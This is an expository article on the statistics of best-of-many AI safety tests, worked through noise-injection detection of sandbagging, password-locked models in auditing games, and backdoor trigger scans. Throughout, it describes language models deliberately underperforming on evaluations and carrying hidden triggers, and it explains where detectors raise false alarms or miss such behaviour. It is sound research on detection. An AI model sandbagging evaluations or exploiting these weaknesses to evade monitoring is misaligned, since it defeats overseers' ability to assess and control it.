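# False alarms from the best of many random trials: extreme-value statistics in AI safety detection

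## What a best-of-many detector is and the statistics it rests on

A best-of-many detector is a test in which an auditor repeats a randomised procedure many times and judges the model by the most extreme result. AI safety researchers use such tests to look for things a model does not show in ordinary use, such as an ability it conceals during an evaluation or a response that an attacker has planted in it. The statistical weakness of these tests is that the largest chance result grows with the number of trials, so an auditor who searches long enough will find something striking even in a harmless model.

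Suppose a language model answers 25 of 100 four-option questions correctly, about what guessing would give, but an auditor suspects that it knows more. The auditor copies the model, adds a small random number to each of its weights (the numerical parameters set by training), and runs the questions again. The auditor repeats this with fresh noise of varying strength until there are 500 noised copies. Most score about the same as the original or worse, but one scores 37. The auditor wants to know whether the noise in that copy disrupted something that had been holding the model back.

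The scores here are illustrative, but Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed the procedure in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. Their version takes five random draws at each of about 100 noise strengths and keeps the best result. A *trial* is one run of the randomised procedure, which here means scoring one noised copy on the benchmark. (Tice and colleagues use the word for a whole sweep of noise strengths.) A *maximum statistic* is a test statistic equal to the largest result over all trials.

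### Why anyone takes the maximum

The auditor in the example is looking for *sandbagging*, which means that a model deliberately scores below its ability during an evaluation. Tice and colleagues include underperformance intended by either the developer or the model, but exclude accidental underperformance. Companies and governments use capability evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a low score can be an advantage.

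Sandbagging is hard to detect because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that an auditor can only measure sandbagging against the model's real capability, which may be unknown. This is why researchers are interested in disturbing the model and watching for a sudden improvement.

Tice and colleagues expect that only some of the noise they add will break whatever produces the underperformance while leaving the underlying skill partly intact. Suppose this happens in one copy out of 100, and that such a copy scores 70% while the rest stay at 25%. Over 500 copies, the average rises by less than half a percentage point, which nobody would notice, but the maximum rises to 70%.

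Rarity is also why people search for backdoors this way. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that users don't grow suspicious. One triggering prompt among thousands would barely change an average.

A *benign model* lacks the hidden behaviour that the auditor is testing for, though it may be odd in other ways. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built one that switches between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while it reasons. They counted it as benign because its scores stayed close to those of the model they started from. Their sandbaggers were password-locked models, which underperform unless a secret string or format appears in the input. To prove the hidden ability,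 the researchers required each sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task.

### How far a score strays by luck

A benchmark score is an estimate, and the usual measure of its precision is the *standard error*: roughly, the typical distance between the observed score and the one the model would average over an endless supply of similar questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

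√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 25% on 100 questions, this gives a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error. A 95% confidence interval, the range researchers most often report, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from about 16.5% to 33.5%. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, a two-point gap between two models is often still within the noise with a few thousand questions.

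The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws from a much larger pool (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Many benchmarks violate this assumption by asking several questions about the same passage. When Miller corrected for this grouping in DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The usual standard-error formula is less reliable on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies and found that, at 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. A model that gets all of 20 questions wrong has a computed standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly, and a heavily sandbagging model may well score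 near zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is more accurate on small samples and runs from 0 to about 16% for a model that gets none of 20 questions right.

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to which questions are in the benchmark and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. All 500 noised copies face the same 100 questions, so the choice of questions cannot make one copy stand out from the others. In one of Miller's worked examples, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to certain, answer randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance. On 100 such questions the full standard error would be 5 points, but repeated runs on the same questions would scatter by about 4.1. For a model that guesses at random, the full 4.3 points comes from answer randomness. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question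 shows no scatter between runs, and its noised copies differ only as far as the noise changes their answers. The textbook formula is therefore a rough guide to how much noised copies vary, and can be too high or too low.

### Null models, p-values, false alarms and power

The best copy's score of 37 is 12 points, or 2.8 standard errors, above 25. To turn that into a probability, the auditor needs a *null model*, which describes how results arise when the thing being tested for is absent. The simplest null model here assumes that every copy guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right on each question. Under this model, a copy picked in advance would have a probability of about 0.005 of scoring 37 or more.

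That number is a *p-value*, the probability under the null model of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the AI model is benign. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this misreading first in a list of 25. A p-value is calculated by assuming the null model is true, so it cannot also measure how likely that model is to be true. With a p-value of 0.005, the chance of sandbagging could be 99% or 1%, because it also depends on how common sandbagging is and on what a sandbagging model would have scored.

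Greenland and colleagues also insist that the calculation depends on every assumption behind it, including how the result came to be presented. If somebody picked out a result because it was extreme, the ordinary p-value no longer has its usual meaning. This applies to the auditor, who singled out the copy with 37 after seeing that it was the best of 500.

Two error rates therefore need separate names. Suppose the auditor decides beforehand to raise an alarm at 37. The *per-trial false-alarm rate* is the chance that one trial reaches this threshold under the null model, here about 0.5%. The *overall false-alarm rate* is the chance that at least one trial in the whole search reaches it, and this is the rate that anyone acting on the test needs. Among 500 guessing copies, two or three should reach 37 on average, so an alarm is likely even if the model is hiding nothing.

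A small p-value can also come from a wrong null model. The guessing model assumes that no copy gets better at the questions. But a benign model might improve under noise for an innocent reason, for instance because the original instructions had interfered with its answers and the noise made it answer more plainly. Such an improvement is real and would show up again on fresh questions. Adjusting for the number of trials corrects only for luck, so to account for innocent improvements the auditor has to know how benign models behave under the same treatment.

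*Power* is the probability that a test raises an alarm when an effect of a stated size is present. If noise frees one copy in 100, and a freed copy always clears the threshold, then 20 independent copies catch the effect 18% of the time and 500 copies catch it more than 99% of the time. If noise frees only one copy in 10,000, 500 copies catch it about 5% of the time. These figures exclude alarms raised by chance. A power figure without an effect size is therefore close to meaningless. Auditors want many trials, despite the additional false alarms, because more trials make them more likely to catch a real effect.

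### Can the model do this, or is it hiding something?

An auditor may want the maximum for either of two purposes. The first is *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, whatever the reason it had not done so before. If a noised copy passes a hard examination, and passes again on fresh questions, the ability is in the weights, and whoever plans the safeguards should assume the model has it. If a benign model improves under the same treatment, that is not a problem for elicitation, because its developer has also learned something useful.

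*Detection* means deciding whether the model has the hidden behaviour. The improvement is evidence of this only to the extent that benign models seldom show one as large, so detection, unlike elicitation, needs a false-alarm rate for benign models. Taylor and colleagues make the same distinction. In their account, elicitation has to make sure that no model ends up underperforming, while detection must avoid both missing sandbaggers and flagging benign models.

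In their experiment, a red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign, and a blue team had to say which were which. In the first phase, the blue team relied on reading transcripts and on a prompt sweep. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, and looked for surprising gains. It classified only one of the five models correctly and reported over 90% credence that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, though the scoring rules gave it a reason to exaggerate. One of these benign models was a plain copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model, padded with layers that do nothing. It gained more from the prompts than one of the real sandbaggers. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so comparison with a trusted model also misled the team.

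In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. It fine-tuned each on a single correct demonstration and kept the stage of training that gave the largest gain, which is again a maximum. With analysis that the researchers finished after the game, this method brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers. It was less reliable for detection. A benign model gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the team continued to believe it was sandbagging. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that, for now, developers would do better to train possible sandbagging away than to rely on detecting it.

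Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The red team had also trained strange habits into two of the benign models to provoke false alarms. In an easier trial game, where the benign models had no such habits, the blue team flagged none of them. However, the padded copy fooled the team even though it had no strange habits.

Tice and colleagues argue that the jumps noise causes in sandbagging models are distinctive enough to be recognized without a benign model for comparison. This claim depends on how high the maximum gets in benign models, so it needs evidence about that maximum.

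### Other searches for the most extreme result

Noise and prompts are only two of the things an auditor can search over.

- **Tokens and classes.** Some backdoor scans score every word fragment as a possible trigger for each output class; *CSO-LLM* (2026) ranks about 30,000 of them per class in a film-review classifier, and in a clean model ordinary strong words such as "loves" and "awful" come out on top.
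- **Positions in the weights.** *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) raises an alarm when the highest score in a scanned window exceeds anything seen in a set of clean models, and two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, crossed that line by 5% and 6%.
- **Questions.** In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary public model, gave false confessions on 3 of 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging, so an auditor who acted on any single "yes" would have flagged it.
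- **Layers.** For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers added noise to one layer of a network at a time, tried many layers and noise strengths, and took the best setting into their main evaluation, where it brought no significant improvement.
- **Steps of a task.** A monitor that raises an alarm if any one step of an AI agent's work looks bad is taking a maximum over the steps, and longer tasks bring more chances of a false alarm.

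## How large the best of many chance results gets

Whether a best score of 37 among 500 noised copies should worry anyone depends on how high the best of 500 copies scores when the model is only guessing. The calculation is simplest for independent trials, where one result carries no information about another. Let F(t) be the probability, under the null model, that a single trial gives a result of at most t. The largest of N results is at most t exactly when all N of them are, and for independent trials the probabilities multiply:

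P(max ≤ t) = F(t)^N.

This formula is exact for every N, as Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, point out. The overall false-alarm rate follows from it. If a is the per-trial false-alarm rate, one trial stays below the threshold with probability 1 − a, so the chance that at least one of N trials crosses it is

1 − (1 − a)^N.

If each trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent trials have a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of producing at least one. For N trials with a false alarm rate of a each, the overall rate is close to N × a while that product is small, and levels off towards 100% as N grows. A false alarm becomes more likely than not after about 0.69/a trials, which is 14 trials at a rate of 5%.

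For the auditor's 100 four-option questions, the binomial distribution gives F exactly:

| Alarm threshold | One guessing copy reaches it | The best of 500 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.52% | 93% |
| 39 | 0.14% | 50% |
| 41 | 0.032% | 15% |
| 43 | 0.0064% | 3.2% |

The best of 500 guessing copies scores 38.7 on average, and it beats 37 in three searches out of four. So the copy the auditor noticed did slightly worse than the best guessing copy usually does.

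### The expected maximum of normal scores

Measuring scores in standard deviations from their mean makes benchmarks of different lengths easier to compare. With enough questions, a single score then roughly follows the standard normal distribution. The next table gives the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws, the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, and the common shortcut √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.

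| Trials N | Expected maximum | Level exceeded with probability 1/N | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.28 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.33 | 3.03 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 2.88 | 3.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.72 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.75 | 5.26 |

The shortcut overshoots by half a standard deviation at 500 trials, or about two questions on the auditor's benchmark. It overshoots because it is really an upper bound. The short proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) shows where the slack comes in. Take normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and any positive number δ. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so δ times the expected maximum is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(δ × max). That exponential is in turn no larger than the sum of the exponentials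 of all N variables, each of which averages exp(σ²δ²/2). Together these steps give

E(max) ≤ (ln N)/δ + σ²δ/2,

and the best choice of δ turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 ln N). Most of the slack comes from the first step, because the exponential gives rare, very high maxima a disproportionate weight in the average. Replacing the largest term with the sum of all of them costs less. However, nothing in the proof requires the variables to be independent, so the bound holds under any dependence.

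A second term brings the formula much closer for independent draws. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the expected maximum as

√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln N),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For 500 draws this comes to 3.07, against a true value of 3.04.

The maximum grows slowly. Doubling the search from 500 to 1,000 trials adds only 0.2 standard deviations. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) still worry about scientists who try many analyses, varying the random seed, the preprocessing or the metric, and report the best one. With generative AI, each extra analysis takes almost no effort, so the number of analyses can rise by orders of magnitude. In an appendix on extreme values, they start from the same F(t)^N and measure the typical best result by the level that a single analysis exceeds with probability 1/N. With 1,000 analyses,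 a result that would occur by chance once in a thousand times is easy to find.

The main text of the same paper quantifies this with its running example. An analysis gives a convincing result 90% of the time if the effect is real and 2% of the time if it is absent, so a convincing result from one analysis multiplies the odds in favour of the effect by 45. If the researcher instead picks the best of 20 independent analyses, the chance of a convincing result when the effect is absent rises to 33%, and the multiplier falls to 2.7.

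Kamitani and Shirakawa propose raising the threshold for a fair evaluation to the 1/N level. That level is too low for an alarm, because the best of N null trials exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% for large N. An ordinary search typically finds a best result near this level, so a threshold that keeps false alarms rare has to be well above it.

### The three possible limits

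To use F(t)^N, the auditor has to know F far out in its tail, where a few hundred null trials provide little data. Extreme-value theory describes how much one can say with less. For averages, the central limit theorem plays this role: the average of many independent results tends to a normal distribution, provided that a single result has finite variance. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for maxima. Suppose that, for some centre c_N and positive scale s_N, the distribution of (max − c_N)/s_N settles down to a fixed shape as N grows, and that this shape isn't a single point. Then, apart from a shift and a change of scale, it must be one of the following:

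| Tail of a single result | Limit | P(rescaled maximum ≤ z) | Growth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, for example normal or exponential | Gumbel | exp(−e^(−z)) | like √(2 ln N) for normal results, like ln N for exponential ones |
| Heavy: the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−α) | Fréchet | exp(−z^(−α)) for z > 0 | like N^(1/α) |
| Bounded: the density near the bound B falls like (B − x)^(β−1) | Reversed Weibull | exp(−(−z)^β) for z < 0 | towards B, with a gap that shrinks like N^(−1/β) |

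With normal scores, the maximum grows slowly and becomes more predictable as the number of scores N grows. A single score has a standard deviation of 1, while the best of 500 has a standard deviation of a little under 0.4. A result clearly above the expected maximum is therefore rare under the null model, which makes thin-tailed scores well suited to a best-of-many test. Majumdar and colleagues note that this narrowing depends on the tail. If the density falls like exp(−x^δ), the distribution of the maximum narrows with N when δ is above 1 and widens when δ is below 1, although the limit is Gumbel in both cases.

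Heavy tails are much worse for the auditor, who can create them by accident. Suppose the auditor reruns each copy three times and divides its average gain by its own standard error, estimated from those three runs. If the scores are normal, this ratio follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails because three runs occasionally agree closely and make the standard error tiny. This distribution has α = 2, so quadrupling the number of copies doubles the typical best ratio. Pooling the runs of all the copies to estimate one common standard deviation would avoid the problem.

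Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the maximum of a bounded score like this can have either a reversed Weibull or a Gumbel limit. Majumdar and colleagues note that the limit is Gumbel if the density vanishes faster than any power of the distance to the bound. In practice, the bound matters only if scores get close enough to it in the number of trials the auditor runs.

The maximum is only one number per search, and estimating a tail from it wastes data. A companion theorem, named after James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, allows the auditor to use every result above a high threshold u. For nearly all the distributions that the first theorem covers, the excess y over the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

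P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, with ξ = 1/α. At ξ = 0 the expression becomes exp(−y/σ), the thin-tailed case. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u − σ/ξ. Some forecasts of rare model behaviour extrapolate a tail this way.

Such extrapolations are very sensitive to ξ. The share of results above u that exceed it by more than 5σ is 0.7% if ξ = 0, 3.1% if ξ = 0.2, and zero if ξ = −0.2. With 50 results above u, the standard error of an estimated ξ is about 0.14, so these cases would be hard to distinguish.

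### Why the exact formula is safer for benchmark scores

When an auditor has a usable null model for one trial, F(t)^N is a better choice than a fitted limit, partly because normal maxima approach the limit "with extreme slowness", as Fisher and Tippett put it. Peter Hall proved in 1979 that the largest error of the Gumbel approximation shrinks no faster than 1/ln N, whatever centring and scaling constants one picks. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, found that with Hall's constants the approximation is off by up to 5.3 percentage points for 1,000 trials and up to 1.5 points for ten billion. Better constants reduce the largest error at 1,000 trials to 1.5 points. For the constants found in most textbooks, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, derived the exact rate, (ln ln N)²/(16e ln N), which is slower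 than Hall's.

Those errors are in the bulk of the distribution, but alarm thresholds lie in the far tail, where the absolute error is small and the relative error can be large. For 500 independent normal trials and a threshold of 5 standard deviations, the exact overall false-alarm rate is 0.014%. The Gumbel formula with the textbook constants gives 0.06%, about four times the exact rate.

*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) breaks the approximation into steps, which shows where most of the error arises. The number of trials that cross a high threshold nearly follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no alarm is close to exp(−N × a). This step introduces an error of order (ln N)/N. Replacing the normal tail with Gumbel's formula introduces a much larger error, of order (ln ln N)²/ln N. An auditor can therefore use the Poisson shortcut with the exact per-trial rate and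 skip Gumbel's formula. At the threshold of 37, the shortcut gives an overall rate of 92.5%, against an exact 92.6%.

The other problem is that benchmark accuracy moves in steps, which a smooth curve hides. On 100 questions, raising the threshold from 42 to 43 cuts the overall false-alarm rate for 500 guessing copies from 7.1% to 3.2%, and no threshold gives exactly 5%. A normal curve also misses the skew of the binomial distribution, and at a threshold of 43 it gives an overall rate of 0.8%, a quarter of the true figure. On very short tests the limit theorem fails altogether because the best score reaches full marks. A model guessing on five four-option questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so the best of 500 attempts is perfect 39% of the time.

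The formula is accurate only if F is, and searching many trials magnifies errors in F. Suppose scores are roughly normal but their standard deviation is 20% larger than the auditor believes, perhaps because questions come in related groups. At a threshold of 43, the overall false-alarm rate for 500 trials is then 12% instead of 0.8%, or fifteen times as high. The same error would hardly matter for a single score in the middle of the distribution.

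### Trials that share a common part

Noised copies of one model all descend from the same weights and answer the same questions, so their scores are likely to rise and fall together. The simplest description of this is a single correlation ρ between every pair of trials. Each standardised result then splits into a shared and a private part:

X_i = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i,

where S and all the Z_i are independent standard normal variables. S takes the same value in every trial, so it cannot affect which trial comes out on top, and it moves outside the maximum:

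max X_i = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · max Z_i.

The expected excess of the best trial over the shared part is therefore √(1 − ρ) times the figure for independent trials. With 500 trials and ρ = 0.8, it is 0.447 × 3.04, or about 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 for independent trials. If one standard deviation is 4.3 percentage points, the best copy should be about 6 points above the common level by chance, rather than 13. In Miller's worked example, the choice of questions accounted for a third of the variance, so ρ is 1/3 and the excess for 500 trials is 2.5 standard deviations.

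When the copies' scores are correlated, an auditor who assumes independence and compares the best copy with the average of all copies will set the threshold too high and may overlook a real jump, because the shared part of the scores cancels in that comparison. The shared part doesn't cancel if the auditor compares the best copy with a fixed figure, such as the 25% expected from guessing. An easy set of questions then raises every copy's score at once and can cause a false alarm. With ρ = 0.8, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.89, much more than the best copy's private excess varies from one search to the next.

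The shared part also changes the shape of the distribution. When it dominates, the maximum over repeated searches looks nearly normal, so a Gumbel curve would be the wrong fit. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) describes the same transition in a related problem, the largest sample covariance among p variables with a common part. Fan and Jiang had shown that, for normal variables, the limit is Gumbel if ρ√(ln p) tends to zero and normal if it tends to infinity. In between, the limit combines the two distributions.

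For normal trials of equal variance, positive correlation can only lower the expected maximum. This follows from a result that *On the cover time of the emerging giant* attributes to Fernique. If the differences between trials vary less in one group than in another, the expected maximum of the first group is no larger. Negative correlation can raise the expected maximum. For two draws, it is 0.56 if they are independent and 0.80 if they always take opposite values. With many trials, negative correlation makes little difference, because the bound √(2 ln N) holds under any dependence and independent trials come close to it for very large N.

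### The effective number of trials

The *effective number of trials* is the number of independent trials that would give the same distribution of the maximum as the actual, correlated ones. At a given threshold t, one can find it by solving F(t)^(N_eff) = P(max ≤ t):

N_eff = ln P(max ≤ t) / ln F(t).

If the same number came out at every threshold, a single figure would describe the whole search. For equally correlated trials it doesn't. The table shows 500 normal trials with ρ = 0.8, judged against a fixed threshold:

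| Threshold, in standard deviations | One trial crosses | Best of 500 crosses, independent | Best of 500 crosses, ρ = 0.8 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | over 99.9% | 24% | 12 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 49% | 3.5% | 27 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 1.6% | 0.19% | 59 |

When the threshold is low, trials tend to cross it in groups, because a high value of the shared part pushes many of them over together. If at least one trial in a search crosses 2 standard deviations, nearly 50 do on average. To cross 4 standard deviations, a trial usually also needs a high value of its individual part, which the other trials don't share, so the average group shrinks to eight or nine. Each group counts as roughly one false alarm, so the effective number of trials rises with the threshold.

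The same effect occurs in genetics. In *eQTL mapping using allele-specific count data is computationally feasible*, Zhabotynsky, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested many neighbouring genetic variants for an influence on a gene's activity. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so their test results are correlated. The effective number of tests increased as the p-value cutoff became stricter. A competing method that uses a fixed effective number of tests for each gene was too cautious at an overall false-positive rate of 1% and more accurate at 0.1%.

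In particle physics, the problem goes by the name of the look-elsewhere effect. Physicists who search for a new particle of unknown mass look for the largest excess of events anywhere in a range. In *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, Gross and Vitells (2010) define the trial factor as the chance of such an excess anywhere in the range, divided by its chance at one fixed mass. For the common case with one signal strength to estimate, they found that the factor is approximately

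1 + √(π/2) · R · Z,

where R is the effective number of independent search regions and Z is the significance at a fixed mass, in standard deviations. In their simulated example R was 5.6, so the factor is about 22 at 3 standard deviations and 36 at 5, for the same search.

Other formulas produce an "effective number", and an auditor can easily pick the wrong one. A second appendix by Kamitani and Shirakawa gives N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) for equally correlated trials. This measures how much information the trials together provide about a common mean. With ρ = 0.1 it never exceeds ten, however many trials there are, so it is a sensible warning against counting similar successes as separate evidence. It is not useful for estimating the maximum. The best of 500 trials with ρ = 0.1 has an expected excess of 2.9 standard deviations, the same as the best of about 300 independent trials. An auditor who looked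 up ten in the table of expected maxima would expect only 1.5 and would mistake a typical chance result for a real effect.

### Trials in a sequence and the extremal index

Some trials come in an order, such as successive stages of a training run or steps of an agent's task. Neighbouring results then resemble each other, but the resemblance often fades with distance. Majumdar and colleagues give a rough argument for this case. If the correlation dies out over L consecutive results, one can cut a sequence of N results into N/L blocks whose maxima are nearly independent. The overall maximum then behaves like the largest of N/L independent block maxima. Because block maxima tend to be larger than single results, N/L is only a rough guide to the effective number of trials. The argument fails if the correlation extends across the whole sequence, as it does when all the results share a component,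 and no general theory exists for that case.

The *extremal index* θ makes the idea more precise. It is a number between 0 and 1 for which, at high thresholds u,

P(max ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(θN),

so the effective number of trials is θN. One can also read θ as the reciprocal of the average size of a cluster of crossings. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, illustrate it with a sequence in which each value is the largest of three consecutive independent draws. A single extreme draw appears in three neighbouring values, so θ is 1/3, and 300 values count as about 100 independent ones.

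How much extreme values cluster depends heavily on the tail of the noise distribution. In a sequence where each value is φ times the previous one plus independent noise, the absolute values have extremal index θ = 1 − |φ|^α if the noise follows Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom. For φ = 0.8 and α = 2, θ is 0.36. If the noise is normal, θ is 1, so even strongly correlated neighbours behave as if they were independent at high enough thresholds.

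Because θ describes a limit, it may be accurate only at thresholds far above any that an auditor would use. For a real threshold, Buriticá and colleagues' finite version is more useful. It divides the expected number of crossings in a block of trials by the probability that the block contains at least one, which gives the average cluster size at that threshold. Their theorem linking this quantity to θ also excludes distributions with a positive probability of taking their maximum value. Benchmark accuracy has such a distribution because a model can get full marks, which is another reason to work at the actual threshold.

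### Estimating the effective number by simulation

With a null model for the whole search, an auditor can estimate the effective number directly. The auditor simulates the complete search many times, including all the dependence between trials, and records the share A of searches in which at least one trial crosses the threshold. If a is the per-trial false-alarm rate at the same threshold, then

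N_eff = ln(1 − A) / ln(1 − a).

In the example with ρ = 0.8 and a threshold of 3 standard deviations, 1,000 simulated searches would produce about 35 alarms, give or take six, which gives an effective number of 27, give or take five. A is already the overall false-alarm rate at that threshold, so the effective number is mainly useful for comparing searches or adjusting to a nearby threshold.

Genetics provides a large example. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) took genetic data from about 3,000 British people who had no disease under study. They labelled a random half as patients, tested 359,491 variants for differences between the halves, and kept the smallest p-value, which corresponds to the largest result. They repeated this 10,000 times. If the tests amount to n independent ones, the smallest p-value follows a Beta(1,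 n) distribution, and the formula 1 − (1 − a)^n gives the probability that it is at most a.

The threshold that 5% of the random relabellings crossed corresponded to 227,838 independent tests, and fitting the Beta distribution to all the smallest p-values gave 216,457. A shortcut that uses only the correlations between variants gave 33,279, which is far too low, at about a seventh of the first estimate. Its inventors had designed it to detect ancestry groups in a population. An auditor who estimated the effective number of tests from a correlation matrix could make the same mistake and set the threshold much too low.

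Fewer simulations may be enough. *Filtering genetic variants and placing informative priors based on putative biological function* describes a version with 1,000 simulated traits that no gene influences, again with a Beta distribution fitted to the smallest p-values. Gross and Vitells needed only 100 simulations. They counted how often the test statistic rises through a low level, which happens several times in each simulation, and used a known formula to extrapolate to high levels. Simulating a significance of 5 standard deviations directly would have taken about ten million runs. Their method relies on a statistic that varies smoothly along the search range, as it does when neighbouring masses share most of their events, but the statistic does not vary smoothly across copies of a model that each have fresh random noise.

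The Beta fit can also fail. *Estimation of a significance threshold for epigenome‐wide association studies* applied the same procedure to five datasets with 467,624 tests each. The effective numbers from the 5% point and from the Beta fit did not agree closely, and for one dataset the Beta distribution did not describe the smallest p-values at all. That dataset needed a threshold almost ten times stricter than 0.05/467,624, equivalent to several million independent tests. Dependence between tests cannot cause this, because if each p-value is valid, the chance that any of N falls below 0.05/N is at most 5%, however the tests are related. An effective number far above the actual number of trials therefore means that the null model for a single trial is wrong.

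## A worked case: adding noise to a model to expose hidden ability

The noise test for sandbagging is a natural place to apply this arithmetic, because its central number is a maximum over hundreds of trials.

### How the test works and what it found

Tice and colleagues compared standard models with models that had been prompted or fine-tuned to underperform. They added normally distributed noise with mean zero to the weights. The noise level, which is the standard deviation, ran from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random seeds at each level, so each model yielded about 500 noised copies.

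The *improvement ratio* reduces all of this to one number:

improvement ratio = (highest accuracy over all noise levels and seeds) / (accuracy without noise).

If a model gets 40% right without noise and the best of its 500 noisy copies gets 60%, the ratio is 1.5, regardless of how the other 499 copies scored.

The standard models had ratios from about 1.00 to 1.14, and the sandbagging models from 1.18 to 10.3. This fits what Tice and colleagues expected, which was that standard models would lose accuracy predictably as the noise grew and sandbagging models would sometimes improve.

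A classifier built on this effect reached an accuracy of 96.2%. Accuracy combines missed sandbaggers and false alarms into one figure. If half of the cases were benign, 96.2% would be compatible with any false-alarm rate from zero to 7.6%. If the rate were 7.6% and one model in a hundred were sandbagging, about seven out of eight flagged models would be innocent, even if the classifier caught every sandbagger.

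Tice and colleagues plotted curves from 100 seeds instead of five to see the response to noise in more detail. Extra seeds make an average curve steadier, but they also raise the maximum. At 100 noise levels, going from five seeds to 100 increases the number of copies from 500 to 10,000, and the expected maximum of independent normal scores rises from 3.04 to 3.85 standard deviations. A ratio from 100 seeds is therefore not comparable with one from five.

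Another of their analyses partly addresses the worry about searching. They ran single sweeps, each testing one seed at all the noise levels, and counted how often a sandbagging model's ratio exceeded the largest ratio of any standard model. This comparison puts the sandbagging model at a disadvantage, because it gets one sweep while the standard models had five. An auditor can also use the share of sweeps that succeed to estimate how many seeds are needed. If one sweep in five succeeds, five independent sweeps catch the model 67% of the time, and if half succeed, five catch it 97% of the time.

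### The argument for doing without a baseline

Tice and colleagues argue that ratios as large as theirs make comparison with a non-sandbagging baseline unnecessary. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Noise does not improve an ordinary model, so its ratio stays close to 1.
2. Sandbagging models have ratios well above those of ordinary models.
3. A given ratio is equally surprising in any model and on any benchmark.
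4. Apart from sandbagging, nothing makes a model improve much under noise.

The published ratios support the claim that ordinary models stay close to 1, though 1.14 is not negligible. They give weaker support to the claim of a wide separation, because the range from 1.18 to 10.3, though mostly far from the standard models, starts only 0.04 above them. For a model that gets 50 out of 100 questions right, that is a difference of two questions. A cutoff between 1.14 and 1.18 would sort every model in the table correctly, but an auditor could choose it only after seeing which models were standard, and the argument was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

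### What luck gives a weak model

The claim that a ratio means the same everywhere is wrong, and the arithmetic of the maximum shows by how much. Suppose noise leaves a model's true accuracy p unchanged and the copies differ only by luck. With n questions and independent copies, the expected ratio is roughly

1 + m√((1 − p)/(np)),

where m is the expected maximum of standard normal draws, or 3.04 for 500 copies. On 100 questions this gives 1.53 for a model with a true accuracy of 25% and 1.13 for one with 85%. The exact binomial figures are slightly different:

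| True accuracy | Average best score of 500 copies | Average ratio | Lowest ratio that keeps false alarms under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.1 | 2.01 | 2.40 |
| 25% | 38.7 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 65.1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 85% | 94.7 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 95% | just under 100 | 1.05 | none |

A weak model gets a higher ratio by chance because the same gain in points is a larger fraction of a small baseline, and because a strong model has fewer points left to gain. No cutoff works for a model with a baseline score of 95%, because the best of 500 copies gets full marks in about 95% of searches, and no score is higher than that.

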